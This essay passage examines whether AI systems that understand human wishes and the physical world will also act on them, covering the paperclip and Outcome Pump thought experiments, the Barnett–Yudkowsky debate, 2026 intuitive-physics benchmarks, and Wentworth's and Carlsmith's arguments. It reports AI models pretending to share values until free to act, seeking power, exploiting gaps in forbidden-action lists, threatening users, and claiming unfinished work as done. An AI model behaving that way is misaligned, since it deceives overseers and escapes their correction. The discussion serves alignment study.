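Marcus complains that the story assumes machines "so dumb that they don't understand anything else", but Bostrom did not mean that. In his 2003 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), making paperclips is the machine's final goal, which means that it wants paperclips for their own sake. It might understand that its makers are horrified, but it would care only because they might switch it off. The book also discusses a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which puts electrodes in their brains.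 Bostrom writes that this machine may know the programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

Yudkowsky, who helped make the paperclip example famous, has said that his version was about a machine whose makers had lost control of its goals, not one that someone had asked to make paperclips. In his version, the machine ended up with the goal of making some tiny, worthless shape.

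In Bostrom's version, the people who chose the goal made the mistake, because the goal leaves out nearly everything they care about. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how easily this happens. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building, and he has a device called an Outcome Pump that makes whatever he specifies more likely. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he specifies that his mother should end up far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air, which moves her away from the centre as he specified but kills her.

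He could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each new rule still allows other disasters, and Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The pump has no mind, so it cannot have misunderstood anything. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values.

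Even so, Marcus had some excuse for his reading. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares explained that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about, but to anyone who remembers only the film, the broom just looks stupid. *Alignment is proven tractable* quotes a speaker who compared AI to a genie and hoped that later systems would have more common sense. The common-sense argument is a good answer to the story as many people have heard it, but not to Bostrom's version.

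### Knowing and caring

The main objection to the argument is that premise 3 is false, because a system can know exactly what we meant and have no goal of doing it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, made this objection in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Bensinger accepts that a superintelligent machine would understand our wishes, perhaps better than we do, but argues that it would act on that understanding only if it already had a goal that gave it a reason to.

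Similarly, people can understand the evolutionary process that made them and still want what they already wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 research agenda points out that people who learn what sex is "for", in evolutionary terms, don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

Bostrom's more general version, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, premise 3 cannot hold for all possible minds, and understanding people does not guarantee caring about them. But the thesis only covers what is possible. Estimating the probability of doom also requires judging how often the systems that companies build will understand people without caring about them. Someone who thinks intelligence tends to bring good values, a possibility Robins took seriously, still has a reason to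 accept premise 3.

Marcus and Pinker both make points that support the objection, though they were explaining why a clever machine need not want power. Marcus notes in the video that no machine could play Go in 1970 and that machines now play it better than any human, but that their desire to take territory on the actual planet has stayed at zero. Pinker argues that being smart is different from wanting something. But if becoming cleverer doesn't make a machine want power, it is hard to see why it would make the machine want to please us.

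Marcus can avoid this problem because he wanted machines to have both common sense and a law against harm. The machine would use common sense to recognize what counts as harm, so that it didn't, for example, refuse to let a surgeon operate. The law would give it a motive to avoid harm. Premise 3 then becomes the engineering claim that, by the time people can build a very capable machine, they will know how to make it obey such a law. This claim is much more reasonable, but it assumes that the hardest part of alignment will be solved.

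Bensinger doubted that it would be solved in time. Programmers have to give a machine its goals before it becomes superintelligent, so they can't ask the superintelligence how to write them. They could tell the early machine to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them, but they would still have to explain "good values" to a machine that does not yet understand the phrase. If they get the explanation slightly wrong, the later machine will notice the mistake and have no reason to correct it.

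### The optimists' best reply

Bensinger was imagining programmers writing an AI's goals in code. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, so a model understands a phrase like "good values" fairly well long before it could overpower anyone. Its makers can then use that understanding in further training by rewarding answers that fit the values the model can already describe. The optimists can therefore accept that understanding good values is different from caring about them, and still argue that a model's understanding makes it much easier to train the model to care.

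Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, has a good illustration of why the values a machine learns might be close enough to ours. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that have learned from thousands of photographs almost never do, and their faces look real. Similarly, a person listing human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom, while a machine that learned them from examples probably wouldn't.

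Grace adds that small errors in an AI's values may be harmless. People's values differ, and most of us don't think the future would be worthless if a stranger's values shaped it. So AI systems with slightly inaccurate values might do no worse than people.

This argument is persuasive about knowledge, but it leaves two problems. First, a program can produce realistic faces without caring about them. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem. Training might produce a system with a quite different goal, which could be almost anything, and the system might understand its situation and pretend to share our values until it is free to act. Second, a powerful system might look for the most extreme way to satisfy what it has learned. A program can recognize faces in photographs very accurately, but of all possible images, the one it scores highest may look nothing like a face.

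A commenter on Matthew Barnett's post, discussed below, argued that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, not only human values. Suppose training tends to produce simple goals, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the system ends up with it. With a poor world model, human values might take 1,000 bits to describe, and a rival goal that does equally well in training might take 990. A better world model might cut these to 30 and 20 bits, but the difference is still 10 bits, so the rival goal remains 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely.

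The numbers are invented, and real training may not work this way. But they show that understanding helps only if it brings human values closer than it brings the alternatives. It might well do so, because people often write about what they value and rarely argue for filling the world with tiny shapes. But other goals, such as getting a high score in training, might also be easy to describe.

Optimists can also cite evidence from how models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites an experiment in which strong instructions against insider trading almost completely stopped a model from doing it. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not.

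### What Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, many people noticed that it could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Some concluded that this refuted Yudkowsky and his colleagues. The usual reply was that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always expected AI to understand human values and had worried about whether it would care about them.

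In October 2023 Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this reply was too easy. He agreed that the institute's researchers had never thought AI would fail to understand us. But he said they had also expected it to be hard to write down a function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. A machine might understand our values without giving us such a function, for instance if it lied or stayed silent when asked.

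GPT-4 gives its answers openly, so Barnett thought it was well on the way to being that function, with judgment about as good as an ordinary person's. He also stressed that it "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". If the man with the Outcome Pump could have connected it to GPT-4, he could have ruled out the explosion by telling the pump to avoid any future that GPT-4 rated as bad. Barnett thought only that alignment now looked easier than the institute had suggested, and wrote, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value."

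Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to be put into the AI's preferences, which was "different from getting it into the AI’s predictive model". He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him by rejecting a claim that Barnett had explicitly denied making.

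Each side is right about a different part of the history. The 2017 agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, warns that a system that can work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. Bensinger had written much the same four years earlier. It is therefore a mistake to say that the pessimists expected AI to misunderstand us and that language models proved them wrong.

But the same agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read, even for simple tasks. It proposed that machines learn them from data instead, as they learn to recognize cats. Soares had warned in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Language models have made that task much easier than he suggested, at least for ordinary situations, and Barnett is right that this deserves some credit. Yudkowsky admitted,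 "We did not expect GPT-4 to happen".

That machines gained this understanding early matters more than who predicted what. Barnett suspects that the institute's researchers expected machines to master language only just before they matched people's general capabilities, too late to use that mastery for alignment. It came years earlier. Bensinger worried about having to explain "good values" to a machine that couldn't understand the phrase. That worry is therefore much less serious than it was in 2013, although his distinction between knowing good values and caring about them still stands.

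Some commenters doubted that this early understanding would be much use. One pointed out that it would be just as simple to program a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Another replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the machine and would lack the context to judge its plans, while a language model could be part of the machine and follow its reasoning from the inside. That is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will act on the advice. The Outcome Pump also had a safeguard, a button for users to press if they regretted their wish, but a burning beam crushed the man before he could reach it.

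Yudkowsky eventually allowed that the central role of language models was a small reason for hope, because it might let people put readable sentences at the centre of a machine's thinking. He thought AI's origin in deep learning was a much bigger reason for pessimism, since nobody can easily see how such systems work. So he and Barnett agree that language models should lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, and differ mainly about how much. The size of the change depends on how much of the problem lay in specifying the right values. Someone who thought it was half the problem has good reason to be more hopeful now. In Barnett's rough summary of the institute's view, it was about 1% of the problem, so solving it completely would change very little.

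## Testing whether AI systems grasp the physical world as people do

The common-sense argument depends on machines having expectations about objects that resemble ours. A good mark in a physics exam wouldn't show this, since many people who have never taken one know that a wardrobe won't fit through a narrow door. Researchers test for this everyday knowledge in several ways. In late 2026, the leading AI systems still do much worse than people on most of these tests, although they are improving quickly and a few systems match people on particular ones.

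### Parked cars and falling dominoes

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that take images or video as well as text. It used 522 questions that an attentive adult can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. On the physical and spatial questions alone, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra again scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, the model's overall score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

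People scored high partly because of how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. Their annotators wrote 3,466, and reviewers threw out most of them, including any without an answer that everyone agreed on. But selecting for agreement among people doesn't explain why the models did so badly. Of the models' wrong answers, 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the way it faced, 41% from failing to infer something hidden, and only 5% from faulty reasoning.

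Models are also weak at precise physical predictions. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) showed 30 models drawings of chain reactions made of ramps, seesaws, pendulums and dominoes, and asked which people in the drawing would die if one of them pushed a ball. The drawings come in nearly identical pairs. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person. The seesaw tips and the spikes hit the person if the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, but the seesaw stays put if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide.

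A model that gives the same answer to both drawings in every pair is right about that person exactly half the time. The best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were right 75% of the time. Four Claude models were right 57–61% of the time and gave identical answers to both drawings in at least half of the pairs. Telling the Claude models where to look or replacing the drawing with exact coordinates helped little. Writing out the deciding calculation for them, along with speeds and other quantities that a still drawing can't show, raised their accuracy to 82–86%.

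Ferrara didn't test people, and many would probably struggle to see whether a counterweight a quarter of a square wider would hold. DominoBench is therefore a better test of physical calculation than of intuitive physics. It does show that a model's fluent description of a scene is poor evidence that it can predict what happens next. The Claude models were often confident. In 63–76% of cases, they put the deciding person's chance of dying at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, but only about 60% of these confident answers were right.

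### Surprise in infants and machines

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a typical experiment using the violation-of-expectation method, a baby first watches ordinary events until the display is familiar. The baby then sees two versions of a new event that differ in one respect. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side, and in the other it never reappears. If babies look longer at the second version, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing.

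Researchers can do something similar with a model that predicts video. The best-known example is V-JEPA, which Meta trained by hiding parts of videos and having the model predict what was missing. It predicts a compressed internal description of the missing part rather than every pixel. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives the first few frames of a video.
2. It predicts the internal description of the frames that follow.
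3. The researchers give it the real frames, and it converts them into the same kind of description.
4. They measure the distance between the prediction and the reality, which is the prediction error, E.
5. They repeat this for the other video in the pair and calculate S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

The model passes if S is above zero, meaning the impossible video was harder to predict. A model that guessed would pass half the time. Researchers call the error "surprise", though the method doesn't require the model to feel anything. Models that only produce text have no such error to measure, so researchers ask them directly whether a video is possible.

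Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) that V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes. On a separate part of IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every physical property tested. Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. V-JEPA scored much lower on two other sets of videos, at 66% and 62%, and a version of the model did no better than an untrained network on collisions.

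This looked like strong evidence that a machine could learn intuitive physics by watching videos. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then made the scenes more realistic in *IntPhys 2*, adding moving cameras and hiding objects for longer. They also filmed each scene in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing course is possible only with it, so a model can't pass by treating one kind of movement as suspicious.

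| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell almost to chance. These scores are from 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash several times, so the table is weak evidence about the best current language models. It still shows that a near-perfect score on simple scenes can be very misleading.

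Two studies from November 2026 give reasons to doubt the measure itself. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening:

| | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Over a solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Over an opening | impossible | possible |

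On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher prediction error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The error depended on how the ball moved and hardly at all on whether the movement was possible. Testing only over the opening would have made the model appear to understand that unsupported objects fall, while testing only over the platform would have made it appear to expect balls to pass through solid objects.

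Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether a model's prediction error rises where the impossible event appears. They marked the part of each video where the event became visible and compared the error there with the error across the whole picture. For one small V-JEPA model, the two measures produced different results on 43 of 150 video pairs. In 19 of those, the model passed when scored on the whole picture but failed when scored on the marked part.

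Infant studies have a similar difficulty. Xu and Cai cite an experiment in which babies looked longer at one region of a surprising scene, although their total looking time did not increase. Psychologists have spent decades devising controls for such problems, and researchers who apply the method to machines need their own controls.

### Films of real experiments

Video generators, which produce a film from a picture and a description, need a different test. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which compares generated films with real ones. It covers 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe into a rubber duck. The generator receives the opening of each experiment and must produce the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right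 time and by the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match those in the real film.

There is no human score because people can't film what they imagine. Instead, the researchers filmed each experiment twice. Even a real ball never rolls exactly the same way twice, so a video generator gets full marks if its video matches the first recording as closely as the second recording does.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in 57.6% of the samples. Some descriptions were wrong or left out information that even a person would need, such as how fast a ball was moving. Some films contained movements unrelated to the experiment that still counted towards the score. After repairing these faults, Rädsch and colleagues tested six video generators, and the ranking changed considerably. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, P-Video fell from fourth to last, and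 OpenAI's Sora 2 rose from last to fifth.

Small differences on the original test therefore mean little. Its more important finding was that a film's visual realism is almost unrelated to how well it follows physical principles. Realistic light on the water in a generated film, for example, is very weak evidence that the generator can predict where the water will go.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict extremely well without having learned why things happen. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using the movement of planets. This is a convenient test because the correct explanation is known exactly. According to Newton, two bodies attract each other with a force

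F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planets' paths, and it became very good at continuing them. They then gave it a small amount of information about the forces and tested how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, because it would already have the right formula in some form. But when they searched for a simple equation that matched the model's force predictions, the one they found was nonsense.

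The model might have managed this as Johannes Kepler did, by finding a pattern without knowing its cause. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. Anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can draw the rest without knowing about gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this comparison to distinguish a model that predicts what happens next from one that captures the mechanism. The difference would matter if a second star passed near the planet, because Newton's law would still predict the planet's path but the old ellipse would not.

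The study has two limits. Its model was about as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by today's standards, so a larger one might do better. And Newton's law isn't part of human intuitive physics. People predicted the positions of the planets for centuries without it, and a child can catch a ball without knowing any equations. So the study shows that accurate prediction, even over a long period, isn't enough to establish what a system has learned, but it doesn't show that the model differs from people.

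### Four checks

Before accepting that a system understands the physical world as people do, a reader can check how it handles unfamiliar scenes, whether its errors resemble human ones, whether it could have used a shortcut, and whether it can act on what it knows.

Tests need unfamiliar scenes because a model that has only memorized what usually happens will be right most of the time. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) simulated worlds with altered physics, where gravity might pull upwards or balls might bounce too high, and asked models what had changed. Many kept answering as though the scene were on Earth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, scoring 36.7% from the text alone, 43.8% with the frames in a random order and 55.9% with the frames in the right order, so it made some use of the movement. People also expect Earth's gravity, but most would presumably notice a ball falling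 upwards.

The pattern of a machine's errors matters because people who work with it can anticipate the kinds of mistakes people make, such as misjudging what happens behind a screen. A machine that is just as accurate but fails on different occasions will sometimes fail when nobody is ready for it. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that take images and text did poorly both at intuitive physics and at matching human behaviour.

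Models often take shortcuts on these tests. *ChronoPhyBench* (2026) describes leading models that came close to human accuracy on standard questions about physical scenes, often by using clues in the wording and ignoring the video, even when it contradicted their answer. To detect such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the frames, and Ferrara used pairs of drawings in which a small change reverses the correct answer.

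Acting is the most demanding test of physical understanding, because it requires the right knowledge at the right moment. Someone may be able to explain why a full tray tips over and still carry it badly. Acting well depends partly on knowing what one's own actions will do. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict the result of an action, and all three had higher errors when given the wrong action, which suggests that they had learned something about the effects of actions. But their errors also rose when the colours in the picture were changed, although this made no difference to the physics.

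A system that fails one of these checks may still understand something about the physical world. People use shortcuts too, and are often clumsy in unfamiliar conditions, such as driving on ice for the first time. The checks are most useful for testing claims that a machine has reached human level.

### A human-level score on Physion

One such claim concerns Physion, a set of short simulated videos in which objects roll, fall, collide or knock each other over. The viewer sees about the first second and a half and must predict whether two particular objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues found in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) that V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions, so the team trained a small classifier to read a yes or no from its internal state. They repeated this eight times from different random starting points.

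The test videos were new to the classifier, but it had trained on about 1,000 videos of each of the eight kinds of event they showed. It scored 90.6% on the training videos, 17 points higher than on the new ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how V-JEPA 2 would handle a kind of event that the classifier had not been trained on.

The errors are where the claim does worst. The near-tie in overall accuracy hides large differences between kinds of event:

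| Kind of event | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Containment | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Collision | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Drop | 69.7% | 74.0% |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |

V-JEPA 2's majority answer differed from people's on 26.4% of the videos. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree whenever exactly one of them was right, which would happen in about

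0.732 × 0.258 + 0.268 × 0.742 ≈ 39%

of cases. If they made the same errors as far as possible, they would disagree in only about 1%. So V-JEPA 2 shares some human errors but makes many of its own.

Li and colleagues compare the 26.4% with a disagreement of only 4.8% among people. This exaggerates the contrast, because the 4.8% comes from splitting about 100 people into two halves and comparing the majority answer of each half. Majority answers vary much less than individual ones, so a single person would presumably disagree with the crowd more than 4.8% of the time. It would be fairer to ask whether V-JEPA 2 disagrees with the crowd more often than a typical person does.

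The result also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a model that learned from still images and processes each frame separately. With the same kind of classifier, it scored 66.9%, so its lead over chance was nearly three quarters of V-JEPA 2's. Much of the task therefore doesn't seem to require learning how things move. They also found that differences between models and people correlated with features of the unseen part of the video, such as the length of the chain of events. They think people run the scene forward in their heads, while the models rely more on what such scenes usually lead to. But the correlation doesn't establish how either group reaches its answers.

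Finally, the test does not involve taking any action. With help from a trained classifier, V-JEPA 2 predicted contact in the test's familiar kinds of scene about as often as people did. That is impressive, but it gives little support to the claim that V-JEPA 2 shares human intuitive physics.

### Language models, video models and robots

Language models that can process visual input are probably the most relevant to the common-sense argument, because they are the most generally capable systems. They don't yet reliably share people's intuitive physics, but they are catching up fast. On Guo and colleagues' questions, Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 scored 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. It is therefore risky to rely on the gap lasting for many years.

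For 21 of the 25 models, the lowest scores were on questions about people, such as why someone stops chasing a bus, rather than on physical questions. GPT-6 Astra got 46.1% of these questions about people right, while human participants got 89.1%. This result is relevant to the second premise of the common-sense argument, that a system which understood objects well would also understand what people want. A model may still have learned a great deal about human wishes from text, even if it can't recognize them on video.

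Video models seem to hold some physical knowledge that they don't reliably use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers using the internal states of video generators and other video models could distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with roughly 55–68% accuracy. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a score of 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a more elaborate classifier, which fell by 24 points when the frames were out of order. The two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the models' internal states contain at least some information about physics. However, a trained classifier can extract information that the model never uses.

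The most favourable recent result comes from *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), in which the stronger models scored close to 100% on a simple measure of intuitive physics. A model passed if its predicted image was closer to the correct outcome than to the starting image. This is a lenient test, because a prediction can pass and still be some way off. Xu and Cai had less success with a model trained on videos from cameras worn on young children's heads. After the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of viewing, it scored near chance on one of their two tests and only slightly above chance on the other.

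Robots show the widest gap between understanding an instruction and carrying it out. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four leading language models control simulated robots. Each model used camera images to choose a movement, then software carried it out and showed the model the result. The table compares the two best language models with Paimon, a leading model built for controlling robots.

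| | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% |
| Paimon | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% |

The language models almost always identified the right object to pick up and often identified where to put it. They scored 68–86% at opening doors but only 10–24% at pouring parts out of a container. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of moves.

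Some of this is clumsiness rather than ignorance. A person who had to move a robot arm by typing coordinates would probably also drop a lot of bowls, and Huang and colleagues didn't test people this way. But they attribute most of the failures in handling objects to a poor understanding of what can be done with an object and where to hold it. GPT-6 Astra's grip on a pot improved when they gave it explicit advice on how to hold one, which a child who has helped in the kitchen a few times wouldn't need.

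## Judging whether understanding leads to safe behaviour

A robot that chooses the right bowl and then drops it has understood its instructions but lacks the skill to carry them out. The third premise of the common-sense argument is that a system which understands what people want will act on it. This premise is about whether the system will try to do what people want, rather than whether it has the skill to succeed.

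When an AI system behaves badly, it can be hard to tell whether it misunderstood or had the wrong motive. It helps to ask whether supplying the missing facts would have stopped it. Suppose a waiter keeps pouring wine for a recovering alcoholic. If he doesn't know about the alcoholism, he will take the glass away as soon as somebody tells him. If he already knows but wants a bigger bill, telling him won't help.

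### Natural abstractions

The best theoretical case that understanding helps give an AI good motives starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world tends to lead very different learners to the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses trees as an example in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Somebody standing fifty metres from a tree might need to know how tall it is and whether it is about to fall, but the exact position of almost any of its molecules makes no difference at that distance. Any learner with limited memory does better by keeping this short summary and forgetting the molecules. So a child, a forester and a neural network should all end up with something like the concept "tree", without anyone arranging it. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often contain a simple internal signal for trees, sometimes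 a single artificial neuron.

A system can predict people well without representing their values in a form that training can use. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a woman's body would predict everything she did, so it would have to contain her values somewhere. But nobody would know where to find them, so nobody could give them to a machine as its goal. If human values are a natural abstraction, a trained network will represent them compactly, and further training could then make that representation the system's goal.

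Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural concept, one a machine would arrive at on its own, even if they are a jumble of instincts left over from evolution. Wentworth's example is a tree, which is also a jumble left over from evolution, though "tree" is a natural concept.

### Wentworth's 10%

Wentworth's argument also needs a second step, in which the network learns to act on the concept. Suppose a company trains a network to predict text, then rewards it for answers that human raters like. The raters are hurried and sometimes wrong. The network might learn to do what people want, or it might learn to do whatever these raters score highly. The second behaviour fits the ratings better because it reproduces the raters' mistakes. But if the network already has a simple concept of what people want, and the ratings are too noisy to show any pattern in the mistakes, doing what people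 want is easier to learn.

The ratings therefore have to be good enough to point the network towards human values but bad enough to hide how the raters go wrong. Wentworth admits that no such middle range may exist. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that further training makes them act on it. Multiplying gives

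0.7 × 0.1 = 7% to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%,

which he rounded to about 10%. He gave perhaps half that for the long run, because people would have to rely on the first such system to help align its successors without any sure way of telling whether it was aligned itself.

The 10% is the chance that alignment happens without any new theory. The other 90% includes cases where people align AI in some other way or stop a misaligned system in time, so it isn't the chance of doom. If Wentworth had become certain that networks represent human values in a simple way, his estimate would have risen only from about 10% to between 10% and 20%, because most of his doubt was about the second step. The failure he most expected there was a system that training had shaped to look as though it was doing what people want.

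In a later comment he was surer of a narrower claim, giving at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are. For example, friends, promises and pain might all be natural abstractions even if the way a decent person weighs a promise against a friend's pain is not. A machine could then have all the right concepts and still combine them in a way that nobody would accept.

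### Comparing human and machine concepts

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the spoon from a cat, a dog and a spoon is treating the two animals as similar, and enough of these answers show how that person groups objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to AI models and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 everyday objects. They could summarize the answers with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a kind of food. The models' groupings were broadly similar to people's.

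The match is weaker in the details. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people's results in classic psychological experiments. The models put things into much the same categories as people did, but they poorly captured finer distinctions, such as people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner and colleagues, 2025) found that image models relied more than people did on how things look and less on what they are.

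All this is only modest evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because language models learn from human writing. They may share our concepts because they copied them from us, rather than because the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts. Where the concepts came from hardly matters for today's models, but it would matter a lot for a future system that learned mainly by trial and error, because it would have nobody to copy.

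The experiments also tested concepts of objects, whereas the common-sense argument depends on concepts like consent and harm. Language models can discuss consent and harm sensibly, which is reassuring, but GPT-6 Astra's poor score on pictures of people's everyday behaviour suggests that models don't yet recognize them reliably outside text.

### Whether safe motives must be human-like

A less demanding argument for optimism doesn't require machines to want what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives, that a world shaped to suit those drives would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligence could create such a world. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts the first claim and thinks people might be safe even if it is true.

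Carlsmith's doubt comes from the order in which a model learns things. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which didn't make people care about spreading their genes. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have done so directly, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns concepts such as honesty before its makers start shaping its motives, so he thinks its motives are more likely to be built around those concepts.

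Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count only the bad news as evidence. Many of them became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. He argues that anyone who did so should have become a little less worried as later chatbots mostly behaved well. The logic is right, but the two pieces of evidence needn't be equally strong. If a pessimist had always expected weak systems to behave well, their good behaviour should barely reduce her worry.

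Even if AI motives turn out to be alien, Carlsmith thinks the danger depends on what job we give the system. An AI that ran the whole future with nobody able to correct it, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, would need almost perfect values, because pursuing even a slightly wrong aim to the limit could be disastrous. Carlsmith would rather build an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting being switched off. Similarly, clients can safely employ an accountant who won't falsify records, even if her hopes for the distant future would horrify them. Her idea of honesty might also differ a little from theirs without causing trouble.

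This works best if the refusal is about actions rather than results. An honest person won't tell a lie even to prevent five later lies, but a machine with the goal of minimizing lies in the world might lock up everyone it suspected of planning to tell one.

Carlsmith compares an AI system with strange motives to image-recognition software. Researchers can alter the pixels in a photograph of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The software clearly doesn't process images the way people do, yet it sorts ordinary photographs well, including ones unlike those it was trained on. Similarly, an AI system with strange motives might behave safely in every situation it actually encounters.

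But Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting. An AI with an ambitious long-term goal and a list of forbidden actions may look for a harmful action that isn't on the list, much as a company barred from bribing officials might hire their children instead. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations. He writes that relying on such motives to stop a system cleverer than us from seeking power "seems extremely dangerous", and he wants people to move to better-understood systems as fast as possible.

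### The pessimists' answer

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient assistant is a better target than a sovereign. They expect attempts to build such an assistant to fail, because power helps with almost any goal, and something in the system would have to outweigh the attraction of power every time. They also think the behaviour of systems that could not take over the world tells us little about the first one that could, because a system that behaves well when it has no chance of taking over may behave differently when it has one.

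Carlsmith accepts that somebody will eventually have to trust an AI system in a situation that no such system has faced before. He hopes developers can make the step small by testing a system thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more responsibility. This is sensible, but it assumes developers have enough time. A company that had just switched to a new kind of AI and had two months before a rival caught up would be changing the system and its responsibilities at the same time.

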